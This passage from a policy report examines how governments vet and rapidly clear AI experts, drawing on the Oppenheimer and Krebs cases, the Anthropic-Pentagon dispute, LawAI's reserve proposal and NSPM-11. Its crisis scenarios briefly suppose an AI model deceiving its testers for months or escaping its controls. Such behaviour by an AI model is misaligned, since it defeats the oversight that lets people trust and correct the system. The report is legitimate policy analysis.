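That denial is hard to accept, because the commission had cleared Oppenheimer in 1947, when it already knew about most of his past conduct, and his advice on the bomb had since made him powerful enemies. But he did lie, and an adjudicator would still take those lies seriously today.

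Edward Teller, the physicist who had pushed hardest for the hydrogen bomb, testified that he thought Oppenheimer was loyal but would prefer to see the country's vital interests "in hands which I understand better, and therefore trust more". This was closer to a judgement about Oppenheimer's trusted standing than about whether he was a spy.

The commission ruled one day before Oppenheimer's consulting contract was due to expire. It could have let the contract lapse and stopped asking for his advice, which would have ended his influence with much less damage to his reputation.

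The procedure was also unfair. The commission's lawyer could use secret files that Oppenheimer's lawyers could not see, and the FBI eavesdropped on Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers. In December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer died, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the decision because the commission had broken its own rules.

### Chris Krebs and SentinelOne

Chris Krebs was the first director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect American elections from hackers. President Trump dismissed him in November 2020 after Krebs said that month's election was secure. He later joined SentinelOne, a cybersecurity company.

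In April 2025 Trump ordered agencies to revoke any clearance Krebs still held and told officials to investigate his time in government. Trump accused Krebs of abusing his office to censor conservative views and of wrongly denying that the election had been rigged. Krebs said the administration was punishing dissent and resigned from SentinelOne to fight the order.

Trump also told agencies to suspend the clearances of Krebs's associates at SentinelOne while officials reviewed whether their access served the national interest. He made no specific allegation against them. SentinelOne said that fewer than ten of its employees held clearances and that it expected no material effect on its business. A similar order could end all the classified work of a small safety group with two cleared researchers. Organisations that recruit former officials for their standing may therefore become targets of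 those officials' political enemies.

The public justification for revoking Krebs's clearance rested mainly on disputed political claims and included no allegation that he had leaked a secret. Trump ordered the revocation before investigators had reported their findings. Krebs would have struggled to get a court to reconsider the security judgement itself, because judges have generally left such decisions to the executive since the Supreme Court decided *Department of the Navy v. Egan* in 1988.

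### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic had extensive formal approval when its dispute with the Pentagon began. DCSA had given it a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) cites evidence, which the government did not dispute, that government users had generally been pleased with Claude.

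In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

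Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said no supplier could have a veto over the department. He gave the company three days to agree to all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he said he would either declare it a supply-chain risk, which could bar it from defence work, or invoke a law to compel its cooperation.

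Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation. Hegseth also told defence contractors to end all business with the company, including non-military work.

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research, gave the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic's terms went further than the law required and that the company wanted a say in military operations. He also accused it of hostility in the press and said its leaders had questioned how the military used Claude during an active operation. The last complaint concerned a remark by an Anthropic executive to another supplier. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

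The basic worry deserves to be taken seriously because commanders need to know how a system will behave before lives depend on it. A government lawyer quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* said Anthropic might alter its software so that it failed to do what the military expected. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), the America First Policy Institute argues that an essential supplier should not keep control over lawful military uses of its technology.

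In August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She noted that the company could not access Claude or switch it off once the Pentagon had installed it, and that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings are hard to inspect. The government's only remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic. She found that officials had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair process.

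Some of the government's own behaviour supported her. The day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. According to news reports in April, the NSA began deploying Anthropic's new model, Mythos.

Anthropic had also challenged a second designation, made under another law, in the federal appeals court in Washington, which upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic could train its restrictions into the model, so a defence system that used Claude might fail when needed. He concluded that the Pentagon had excluded the company over a contract term rather than to punish it for its opinions.

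The wording of the two laws helps explain the different results. The first covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", while the second covers manipulation by "any person". The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that, under the second law, the appeals court looked at what a supplier did to its product and did not require a bad motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson objected in dissent that Congress had passed the law to deal with threats such as foreign sabotage, and that an American company openly building in safety limits was a different matter.

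The judges also disagreed about how much could go wrong in practice. Lin noted that Anthropic can change a model only by replacing it, and that the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new one before use. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the appeals court thought it was enough that Anthropic trained Claude and could, in theory, send updates. The court's concern is reasonable because tests can miss unwanted behaviour. But the same concern applies to every developer, and Anthropic had told the Pentagon about its two limits in advance.

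The evidence better supports the Pentagon's decision to choose another supplier than its decision to call Anthropic a security risk. A customer can reject a contract term without deciding that the seller may commit sabotage. Hegseth's attempt to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic is especially hard to explain as a way to protect military systems.

The California ruling blocks the first designation, but the second remains in force, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. In June, while both cases were pending, the White House told agencies in NSPM-11 to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit government use. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen and Horowitz connect this rule to the dispute.

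On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. A week later, 17 former senior security officials, including a former Director of National Intelligence, supported the request. They argued that Hegseth had announced his conclusion before finding reasons for it (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On 18 November, the government opposed the request (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

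Anthropic lost the Pentagon's trust despite its advisory council and its years of work with agencies. The company still had Mythos, which other parts of the government wanted, and enough money to fight in two courts. An independent researcher who fell out with the same officials would probably have neither, and the officials could end the relationship by not contacting the researcher again.

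## How fast can a government clear experts when it is in a hurry?

A government can show an expert secrets on the day it decides to if it skips the usual checks. President Trump gave some White House staff access to highly sensitive intelligence this way in January 2025. An interim clearance, which involves some vetting, probably takes several weeks, and hiring the expert can take longer. To have dozens of vetted experts at work within days of a crisis, an agency would have to clear and hire them beforehand.

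### The legal shortcuts

American officials have several ways to share classified information with someone who has not been through the full process.

| Shortcut | Who decides | How fast | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interim clearance | The agency that vets the person | Days or weeks at best | Some agencies allow very little work on one |
| Temporary access to a higher level | An agency that can grant clearances | Depends on the agency | Mainly helps people who already have a lower clearance |
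| One-time access | An agency that can grant clearances | Depends on the agency | Does not cover continuing work |
| Emergency disclosure | The head of an agency, or a delegate | As fast as the decision | Requires an imminent threat to life or a need to defend the homeland |
| Priority processing | The sponsor asks and pays | Faster than the usual months | The full checks still have to happen |
| Sanitised summary | The agency that holds the secret | Days, if officials agree on the wording | Leaves out details an expert may need |

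ODNI's *Temporary Eligibility* (2020), a directive to the whole executive branch, governs interim clearances, temporary higher access and one-time access. Officials may grant them only when they decide it is in the interest of national security.

According to DCSA's *Interim Clearances*, an official decides whether to grant an interim clearance when the full investigation opens, and the clearance generally lasts until the investigation ends. To grant one, the official must find that access is clearly consistent with national security, so an applicant whose form lists parents in Beijing would probably have to wait for the full process.

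The early checks can be very light. In February 2026 the Code of Federal Regulations still contained an older set of minimum checks, although ODNI had replaced the underlying policy in 2020. For a Secret clearance, officials had to review the applicant's form and request a quick search of official records, but they did not have to wait for the results. For someone new to Top Secret work, they also had to request an expedited full investigation and check FBI records and two indexes of past investigations.

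One of LawAI's interviewees said the Pentagon had recently begun to issue interim clearances within days or weeks. But some agencies rarely use them, and others restrict holders so tightly that they can do little useful work. An interim Secret clearance also generally excludes Restricted Data, so a tester who holds one usually could not check a model's answers about nuclear warheads.

Emergency disclosure requires no clearance. Under the *Emergency authority* section of the Code of Federal Regulations, the head of an agency can reveal classified information to people who would not normally be eligible, but must limit how much they learn. If a foreign group were using an AI model to cut power to hospitals, an official could tell an uncleared researcher how the group was controlling the model and ask her how to stop it. The official probably could not use this authority to consult her about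 a model that may have been deceiving its testers for months, because that threat would be harder to call imminent.

Priority processing keeps the full checks but moves a person up the queue. LawAI notes that it costs more than a standard Top Secret investigation, and recommends a permanent fast track for AI experts that agencies could switch on in an emergency. Fifty such cases would barely delay anyone else, because DCSA handles nearly 1,500 initial investigations a day. But investigators would still need answers from outside sources, such as a former employer in Zurich, and adjudicators would also have to give these files priority.

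An agency that holds a secret report can write a sanitised summary for an expert who is not cleared to read the original, leaving out details that would expose its sources or methods. NNSA's list of warning signs for the nuclear classifier served a similar purpose. But whoever writes the summary has to know which details matter. An intelligence analyst might remove a line from a computer log to protect a source, without realising that an AI expert could have used it to identify which model the attackers were using.

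### The White House list of January 2025

On his first day back in office, Trump issued the *Memorandum To Resolve the Backlog of Security Clearances* (2025). He said a backlog left by the Biden administration was keeping new staff out of the buildings and computer systems they needed. He told the White House Counsel, the President's official lawyer, to send the security office a list of names. Everyone on the list immediately received an interim Top Secret clearance with SCI access for up to six months. The counsel could later add people to the list or revoke anyone's clearance.

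Trump required no check before granting access, not even a review of the person's form. NOTUS's *Trump’s Rush List for Security Clearances Poses Risks* reports that staff were getting access without any of the usual background checks. Orpett (2025), in *Presidential Action on Security Clearance for White House Employees*, says only that they did not need full investigations. The security office may have run some checks anyway.

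Members of the Senate Intelligence Committee told NOTUS they had not seen the list and did not know how many people were on it. Republican senators defended the order and said the backlog had left Trump little choice, though some admitted it could be dangerous. Experts pointed out that officials already had a legal way to speed up temporary clearances. Without the list, outsiders cannot tell whether anyone on it later failed a full investigation or misused what they read.

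The six-month limit could also have been too short. Someone whose full clearance took 205 days, the government-wide average in late 2025, would have lost access about three weeks before the final decision unless officials extended it.

A President could presumably clear AI experts the same way. But everyone on the 2025 list already had a job in the White House. An outside safety researcher would need a post or a contract, and an official to put her name on the list.

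### Why hiring can take longer than vetting

The Partnership for Public Service, a non-profit that works on federal hiring, estimates that loans under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act take three to six months from the first paperwork to the person's first day, which may include some of the time spent on vetting. LawAI's study, which also draws on interviews, applies this estimate more broadly, stating that even the government's expedited hiring routes routinely take that long. It is the study's most quoted figure.

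Other hiring routes may be faster. LawAI thinks an agency could appoint an expert or consultant quickly, although internal reviews might slow it down. It estimates that hiring would take weeks or months under Schedule A, a group of hiring powers that let agencies skip the usual competition. One of these powers covers critical hiring needs and seems well suited to a crisis, but it limits service to 60 days in any 12 months. One expert said that direct hire, another route, had occasionally taken only several days, not counting the clearance.

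LawAI's evidence for these faster routes is weaker still, because several of the figures come from a single interviewee. Nobody has tried to bring in dozens of AI experts at once through any of these routes. The interviews are more convincing on why hiring is slow, because people who have worked in the system can describe which steps delay it.

New staff also need building passes, computers and accounts, which normally take a few weeks to arrange. In a crisis, several agencies might compete for the same few experts without knowing it, because each does its own hiring. LawAI considers whether one agency should hire for all of them, but warns that that agency's staff could be overwhelmed.

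### LawAI's proposed reserve

LawAI's most ambitious proposal is a national reserve of AI experts. A small office inside an agency would recruit them from companies, universities, non-profits and independent research. It would start the clearance process as soon as they joined, and they would keep their ordinary jobs until the government called them up. Working with the newest models in those jobs would also keep their knowledge current. The White House ordered a reserve of its own in NSPM-11 in June 2026.

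Members would serve as special government employees and keep their outside salaries. LawAI suggests paying them ordinary federal rates while on duty, or a higher rate if Congress allows it. They would have job protection like that of military reservists.

Former officials warned LawAI that civilian reserves are especially prone to confusion. Members come from different institutions, have rarely worked together and may not know who is in charge. The study therefore recommends regular exercises, perhaps twice a year, in which members and agencies work through a simulated crisis. The office could hold them alongside major AI conferences, which many members would attend anyway.

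LawAI doesn't recommend which part of government should run the reserve. The White House would bring prestige, but a programme there could disappear when the President's priorities changed. The Department of Homeland Security has emergency powers and experience of calling up extra staff, but several researchers at frontier companies said they would be less likely to join a programme it ran, citing its bureaucracy and objections to some of its work. NIST has expertise in AI through CAISI but little experience of crises. The Energy Department has many scientists and long-standing ties with outside laboratories, although emergency response isn't its main job. It also grants its own clearances, which makes it a strong candidate if the main aim is to clear people quickly.

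Experts have reasons to stay away from government work, including lower pay and the demands of their ordinary jobs. Their employers may also refuse to release them during a crisis, when the company needs them most. But a company whose model had caused the crisis might be very willing to send people, since helping could protect its reputation. The government would need their knowledge of the model, but it would also need experts from elsewhere to check what they said.

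An agency can do something similar on a smaller scale without waiting for a national programme. It can hire an expert on an as-needed basis, clear her and give her no work until an emergency. LawAI calls this a "zero-hour" appointment. An agency can keep a consultant in such a post indefinitely by renewing the appointment. Zero-hour posts would particularly suit independent researchers, who cannot come on loan.

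### Standing contracts

Agencies can also put experts on retainer through a contract and pay them only for the hours they work. The Federal Emergency Management Agency does this for disaster supplies and services. It holds competitions and awards contracts before a disaster so it can place orders as soon as one happens.

LawAI recommends that agencies bring in AI experts through umbrella contracts with several organisations. These contracts usually take several months or more to set up, but experts interviewed for the study said an agency can then order a specific piece of work within a few weeks, or a month or two at most. Choosing a supplier under the normal rules can take up to two years. In urgent cases, an agency can skip full competition, and a losing bidder's complaint does not stop the work.

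An agency may be able to redirect contractors it already pays. One expert told LawAI that many intelligence contracts let the agency change the work if its mission demands it. These contractors already have clearances and access to government systems, but few of them may know much about frontier AI. Alliant 2, a large government-wide contract, covers AI and includes suppliers such as IBM. But it seems to be mainly for modernising agencies' computer systems, which requires different skills from working out why a model has escaped its controls.

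During the COVID-19 pandemic, the government relied heavily on "other transaction" agreements, which are exempt from most purchasing rules, for work such as developing vaccines and diagnostic tests. These agreements are intended for research and prototypes, so an agency probably couldn't use one just to buy advice. CAISI can't use them because it is part of NIST, which cannot sign them.

Contractors also cannot make decisions on the government's behalf. An agency must have its own staff who can judge a contractor's work and suggest alternatives. An agency that brings in contractors because it has no AI experts will struggle to meet that requirement.

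### A Cold War reserve that nobody called up

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the US President create a reserve of executives to fill government posts in a national defence emergency. The resulting National Defense Executive Reserve drew mainly on volunteers from industry, who were to stay in their own jobs until called.

The government never activated the reserve. LawAI cites a 1983 review by Congress's auditors, who found that it had few members and very little money. Agencies recruited and trained people inconsistently, and did not give them specific enough jobs to do in an emergency. The reserve has been defunct since the end of the Cold War, despite recent attempts to revive it.

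An agency could easily repeat some of these failures. It might announce a reserve, clear a hundred people and then neglect the reserve because it produces nothing visible until a crisis. The exercises that LawAI recommends would help, because an official planning one must decide what each member would do. The agency would also find out which members it can no longer reach.

The comparison is limited because the Cold War reserve was for executives who would run parts of the government, while an AI reserve would mostly do technical work. A vague assignment is less of a problem for someone who knows how to find a hidden fault in a model. But the old reserve's history is better evidence of how well a new one would work than a forecast is, and it suggests that clearing the members is only a small part of making a reserve work.

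### Fifty experts on day 0

Suppose an intelligence agency learns that a foreign group is using a stolen American AI model to break into power companies. On day 0, the agency decides to bring in 50 outside experts, who will need SCI access. All 50 are US citizens, and none holds a clearance unless the agency has a reserve of cleared experts.

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
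| Choosing the 50 people | 14 days | Assumed |
| Filling in the clearance form | 7 days | Assumed, within the range agencies gave GAO |
| Early checks for an interim clearance | 24 days | Average for preliminary determinations, used as a stand-in |
| Full Top Secret clearance | 243 days | Latest average for contractors |
| SCI approval and briefing | 14 days | Assumed |
| Hiring, ordinary | 90 days | Bottom of LawAI's range |
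| Hiring, urgent | 30 days | Assumed |
| Share who get an interim clearance | 60 per cent | Assumed |
| Writing and approving a sanitised summary | 10 days | Assumed |
| Calling up and briefing the reserve | 3 days | Assumed |

In the ordinary process, the agency spends 14 days choosing people, 243 days clearing them and 14 days on SCI approval, so the average expert starts on day 271. Hiring runs alongside vetting and finishes on day 104, so faster hiring would not let experts start sooner. In April to June 2026, the slowest tenth of Top Secret investigations took about 135 days longer than the average. With the same delay, the five slowest experts here would start around day 406.

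With interim clearances, the agency can choose people, collect their forms, run the early checks and approve SCI access in 59 days. Urgent hiring fits within the same period, but ordinary hiring would delay the start to day 104. The example assumes that only 30 of the 50 experts, or 60 per cent, can start work on interim clearances. This is lower than the vetting oversight council's estimate of about 80 per cent for applicants in general, because AI experts have more foreign ties than most.

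The President could instead order immediate access for everyone, as Trump did in 2025. The agency would still have to choose and hire the experts, so they would start on day 44, only 15 days sooner than with interim clearances. The order would let in all 50 experts instead of 30, including the 20 whose files had worried the officials who read them.

Sanitised briefings could begin on day 14, because officials can write the summary while they choose the experts. The experts could advise from outside without being hired. They could start on the technical problem straight away, but nobody could show them the intelligence behind the summary or fully answer their questions.

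Suppose the reserve has 100 people whom the government has already hired and cleared for SCI, and half can leave their jobs at short notice. The agency would have its 50 experts on day 3. At DCSA's 2023 prices, the 100 investigations would have cost about $541,000.

| Route | Day experts start | Experts with SCI access on day 60 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary processing | 271 on average | 0 |
| Interim clearance | 59 | 30 |
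| Presidential order | 44 | 50 |
| Sanitised briefing | 14 | 0, but all 50 are giving advice |
| Reserve | 3 | 50 |

The reserve's result depends heavily on the assumptions. If only a fifth of its members came, the agency would have 20 experts on day 3. If the reserve belonged to another department and the agency did not accept its clearances, the experts might wait weeks or months. LawAI heard that such delays can happen even when a person's existing clearance is as high as the new job requires.

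An agency without a reserve would do best to use several routes together. On day 14 it could give all 50 experts the sanitised summary, ask them to fill in their forms and start the hiring paperwork. Thirty would get SCI access on day 59, while investigators continued with the other 20. If one expert's help proved essential to stopping an attack that threatened lives, an official could use the emergency rule that same day to tell her what she needed to know.

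Choosing people takes the first two weeks in every route except the reserve, and this would be the easiest delay to remove. An agency could draw up a list of outside experts in advance and keep it current without clearing or paying anyone. That would shorten each of the slower routes by up to two weeks.

### What money and political will can speed up

Money can shorten any wait caused by a queue. Agencies could hire more adjudicators, pay for priority processing and employ recruiters who understand AI. They could also clear experts they may never need. At about $5,400 each, clearing 1,000 people would cost $5.4 million, which is small compared with the damage from a serious attack on the electrical grid. A larger pool would also make the government more likely to have the right specialist.

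A government in a hurry can remove a step or change who is allowed to skip it. Agency heads can grant more interim clearances and tell their staff to accept other agencies' clearance decisions. The President can order immediate access, and Congress can create a new hiring power for AI experts. These measures are quick because officials accept a risk that the normal process exists to reduce. If they clear the wrong person, she will still know what she has read even if they revoke her clearance.

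A later government may reverse an official's decision to take such a risk, as Oppenheimer's case showed. An expert cleared in a crisis because the government badly needs her might face a similar review once the crisis is over.

Some delays would remain even with unlimited money and support. Investigators cannot make a foreign government answer their questions, and skipping those questions leaves gaps in what they know. Experts have to agree to come, and their employers may want them elsewhere. Newcomers also need time to learn what an agency can do and which of its officials can act on their advice. Regular exercises can teach some of this in advance, but an expert who first arrives during a crisis will have to learn it from people who are already busy.

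## What have governments done since 2023 to bring AI experts inside?

Since 2023 Britain has hired dozens of AI researchers into government, and two American presidents have ordered their agencies to recruit more. It is much less clear whether these efforts have produced experts with security clearances. Britain filled its posts quickly, partly because it initially required only a basic check. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a reserve of outside AI experts, but officials do not appear to have named any members. Neither government seems to publish a count of the AI experts it has cleared, so either may have done more than outsiders can see.

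### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain started with a £100 million taskforce. When its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, arrived in the summer of 2023, it had one full-time researcher on frontier AI. Hogarth recruited from AI companies and universities, and that November the government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute (renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025). By May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical staff, including people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its American counterpart, CAISI, was still smaller than that in late 2025.

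In its job advertisements, the institute has generally asked for the Baseline Personnel Security Standard, which covers identity, work history, the right to work in Britain and unspent criminal convictions. It has also strongly preferred people who could pass a Counter-Terrorist Check, and warned that some posts need more. Because the baseline check is not a security clearance, the institute can hire someone to study deception in AI models and seek a higher clearance later if the work requires it. This suits people who have just moved to London from California, who usually haven't lived in Britain long enough for a Security Check clearance.

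The taskforce had a link to the intelligence agencies from the beginning, as the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, joined its advisory board in 2023 alongside academics such as the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The institute also works on cyber risks with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ. An arrangement like this can let a few cleared staff take questions to the agencies while most of their colleagues work on unclassified tests.

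Britain's experience is good evidence that a government can recruit AI researchers quickly when it creates a new body for them with senior politicians' support. It is weaker evidence about clearances, because there seems to be no public figure for how many of the institute's staff hold Security Check or Developed Vetting clearance, or for how long they waited to get it.

### National Security Memorandum 25

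In National Security Memorandum 25 of October 2024, the Biden administration told five departments and the intelligence agencies to revise how they hired and kept people with AI skills (White House, 2024). They had to identify financial, organisational and security obstacles, and consider ways to attract experts from industry, universities and civil society. They also had to use every power they had, including "expedited security clearance procedures as appropriate".

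Agencies could have complied without clearing anyone faster. They had 120 days to find AI training for existing staff, but no fixed deadline for the new hiring policies, which they could write during their regular reviews. The instruction on clearances included no target for the number of experts and no new way to shorten the process.

The White House also declared it a national-security priority to help highly skilled foreign AI experts enter and work in the United States, reasoning that the American AI industry depended heavily on immigrant scientists and entrepreneurs. Officials had 90 days to start looking for ways to speed up visas for people who work with sensitive technologies. A visa would not have let these experts read classified reports, but some immigrants become citizens, so the policy might have given agencies more people to clear several years later.

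President Biden left office less than three months after signing the memorandum. That is much shorter than the average wait for a Top Secret clearance, so we can conclude little from the lack of visible results about whether his approach could have worked. The memorandum formally remained in force for another 16 months, but there seems to be no public evidence that anyone got a clearance faster because of it.

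### Hiring under NSPM-11

In June 2026 President Trump replaced Biden's memorandum with NSPM-11. The White House's *Fact Sheet* described the earlier order as outdated and complained of its "ideological mandates". Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, wrote in a joint commentary with Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's former chief responsible AI officer, that he saw more continuity than change in the policies themselves. On recruitment, though, the public text of NSPM-11 does not mention security clearances and has no policy on attracting foreign experts, both of which the Biden administration had included.

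Section 5(a) directs agencies to use special hiring and pay powers and new recruitment programmes to bring in technical AI staff faster. The White House set no target or deadline for this.

Pay has changed the most. Sandiford (2026), in *400 federal positions will now earn salaries of $400,000*, reports that the Office of Personnel Management issued a final rule in August covering up to 400 national-security roles. The $400,000 salary is more than double the 2025 cap on base pay for outside experts and consultants. It is still far below what the best-paid researchers at frontier companies earn, but it could attract someone from a university or a non-profit. AI specialists will presumably compete with other experts for these posts.

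The main new recruitment programme is the US Tech Force, which the administration announced in late 2025. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, wants about 1,000 engineers to serve for two years each. The first started work in early May 2026, according to WTOP's *OPM chief touts hiring push after 300,000 worker departures last year* (2026). FedScoop's *Cisco, Scale AI among new batch of Tech Force partners* reports that, by the programme's own count that month, it had hired about 200 people but only around 10 had started. Neither outlet explains the gap. Vetting may account for some of it, but recruits also have to leave their old jobs, and some may have been waiting to graduate.

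The Tech Force is mainly for people early in their careers, but it is also meant to take managers on unpaid leave from private companies. Partner companies can nominate their own employees for temporary government service. All the partners FedScoop names are companies, including OpenAI, xAI, Palantir and Scale AI. A researcher at a safety non-profit could presumably apply as an individual, but her employer would have no arrangement for nominating her.

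In July OPM also told agencies to cover AI hiring in their staffing plans for the next fiscal year. MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Prioritize Tech Talent in FY 2027 Hiring Plans* reports that at least a third of outside recruits should be early in their careers. Agencies must test all outside recruits with a validated technical assessment or an approved alternative. Testing could help independent researchers with unusual résumés, whom hiring teams might otherwise reject without looking at their work.

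The government has been losing technical staff at the same time. FedScoop cites OPM data showing that more than 16,500 people in IT roles have left since Trump returned to office. Most were probably not AI specialists, but a fully staffed Tech Force would replace only about one in sixteen. Horizon, which places experts in federal offices, reports in its guide *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lost about a third of its staff in a year. The President had just given the agency several new responsibilities in AI security.

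### The AI National Security Strategic Reserve

Section 5(b) of NSPM-11 requires OPM to "initiate efforts to establish" an AI National Security Strategic Reserve. Its members would be AI experts from outside government who would help with national-security problems as needed. OPM must coordinate with the Secretary of Homeland Security and consult the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the intelligence agencies and several White House officials.

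OPM only had to begin work by the deadline of 3 October 2026, so a few planning meetings might have been enough. Officials do not appear to have announced a launch, a budget, a list of members or rules for joining. They may have started privately, and an agency might reasonably keep members' names secret so that foreign spies cannot target them. But a reserve needs volunteers, and it is hard to recruit them from universities and non-profits without telling people that it exists.

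| Question about the reserve | What is publicly known |
| --- | --- |
| Who leads it? | OPM |
| Who are its members? | Nobody has been publicly named |
| Will members need clearances? | The memorandum does not specify |
| Can researchers at non-profits join? | The wording allows it, but there are no published criteria |
| When will it be ready? | There is no published date |

Horizon describes the reserve as "a vetted pool", but the White House memorandum does not use the word "vetted". Without vetting in advance, the reserve would be little more than a contact list. It would still save a couple of weeks in choosing people, but most of them could not see secret evidence when a crisis began. If OPM had started clearing members on the day of the deadline, and they had waited as long as the average contractor's employee, they would have become eligible for Top Secret access in early June 2027,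 almost exactly a year after Trump signed the order.

Researchers at non-profits are "non-governmental AI talent", so the text doesn't exclude them. In its fact sheet, the White House promises "top non-governmental experts", which leaves officials to decide who counts as top. If they judge by job titles and company names, they could easily miss a small group like the five researchers in Berkeley.

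LawAI did not discuss OPM as a possible host for its own proposed reserve. OPM knows the hiring rules better than any other agency and could remove some of the delays itself. But it no longer conducts most background investigations, and it is not an intelligence agency with secret reports to share. A security agency would still have to sponsor the members, decide what they need to know and give them work.

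Americans for Responsible Innovation's *America's military is racing to integrate AI* treats the order as official recognition that the government needs experts it can call up quickly, but says policymakers have not gone far enough. It cites reports that the Pentagon cannot accurately identify which of its posts require AI skills. That would be a serious problem for a reserve too, because OPM cannot recruit the right specialists until agencies can tell it which kinds they lack.

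### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, the day after the reserve's deadline, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) reports that Trump had said the previous month he would model it on the Space Force, a branch of the military. So far it looks more like a committee. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* names three other members, all senior officials: Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Kupor of OPM.

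None of the four is an AI researcher. Clayton is a lawyer who once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, and Kupor was a managing partner at a venture capital firm. But they have the authority to bring researchers in. Clayton's office sets government-wide clearance policy, Kupor's must start the reserve, and Michael oversees research at the department with the most clearance holders. If they agreed to clear a hundred outside experts, few officials could stop them. Michael also wrote the memo that justified designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, so some researchers may doubt that he would welcome advisers who disagree with him.

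The force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the federal government's role, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. Counted from the announcement, the deadline is around 1 February 2027. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the groups the force will consult: consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. A safety non-profit could count as a public interest group. But officials can consult a group without showing it anything secret, and the early announcements did not mention clearances for outsiders.

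### Ending contracts with companies

NSPM-11 can also take experts off classified work by ending their employers' contracts. Section 3(b) directs the heads of security agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies. One of those policies is that no company should be able to disable, weaken or materially change an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval.

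An agency can end a contract for default, which means the company failed to meet its obligations, or for convenience, which requires no fault. The rule also covers subcontractors. An agency head can grant a waiver for up to a year if national security requires it, for example to keep a testing arrangement or continue sharing intelligence about threats. The agency head must report each waiver to two White House advisers within 30 days and cannot delegate the task.

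People who had no part in the dispute could lose their access. Suppose a small safety-testing firm does all its classified work as a subcontractor to a large AI developer, and the Pentagon ends the developer's contract. The firm's researchers would no longer have a reason to see classified information. If they found no other classified work within 24 months, they would need new clearances.

Horowitz, commenting on the Anthropic dispute, asks how the country benefits from losing the talent and technology of one of the world's leading AI companies. Nguyen thinks the memorandum leaves open whether the developer, the President, the courts or Congress decides which uses of AI are acceptable. He would like Congress to write the limits into law. Until it does, a company cannot be sure which of its own safety rules might lead it to lose a contract, and its cleared staff do not know how long they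 will keep their access.

### Vetting inside AI companies

Governments may want to vet AI developers' staff who never see government secrets, because some of them can access model weights or unpublished research that a foreign state would like to steal. Section 4(c) of NSPM-11 lets security agencies help willing companies with this, and names the NSA's AI Security Center as one channel.

The provision is voluntary, and the White House did not define "assisting with personnel vetting," which could mean anything from advice on interview questions to checks against intelligence files.

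| Kind of vetting | Who decides | Can foreign staff pass? | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company's own background check | The employer | Yes | The employer cannot search intelligence files |
| Company sends names to an agency | The employer, after the agency's advice | Yes | An employee might never learn what the agency said |
| Check that the law requires for certain jobs | Depends on the law | Depends on the law | Congress or a regulator would have to create it |
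| Full security clearance | A government adjudicator | No | The person needs a reason to see classified information |

Full clearances are poorly suited to engineers who guard a commercial model's weights. The weights may be worth billions of dollars, but they are not normally classified, so these engineers have no legal need for a clearance. The government could classify the weights or give the company secret work, but either step would bring many other restrictions.

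Nuclear power plants offer a better precedent. Federal rules require their operators to investigate anyone allowed into sensitive areas without an escort, and the investigation includes an FBI fingerprint check. Most of these workers don't need a security clearance. A similar rule for AI companies could cover only the few people who can copy a model's weights or change its safeguards.

The deadline for agencies to form these partnerships was also 3 October. Developers already have some cleared staff, because companies such as Anthropic do classified work for the government. But there seems to be no public evidence that agencies have begun a wider programme to vet developers' employees.

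### The recording device at OpenAI

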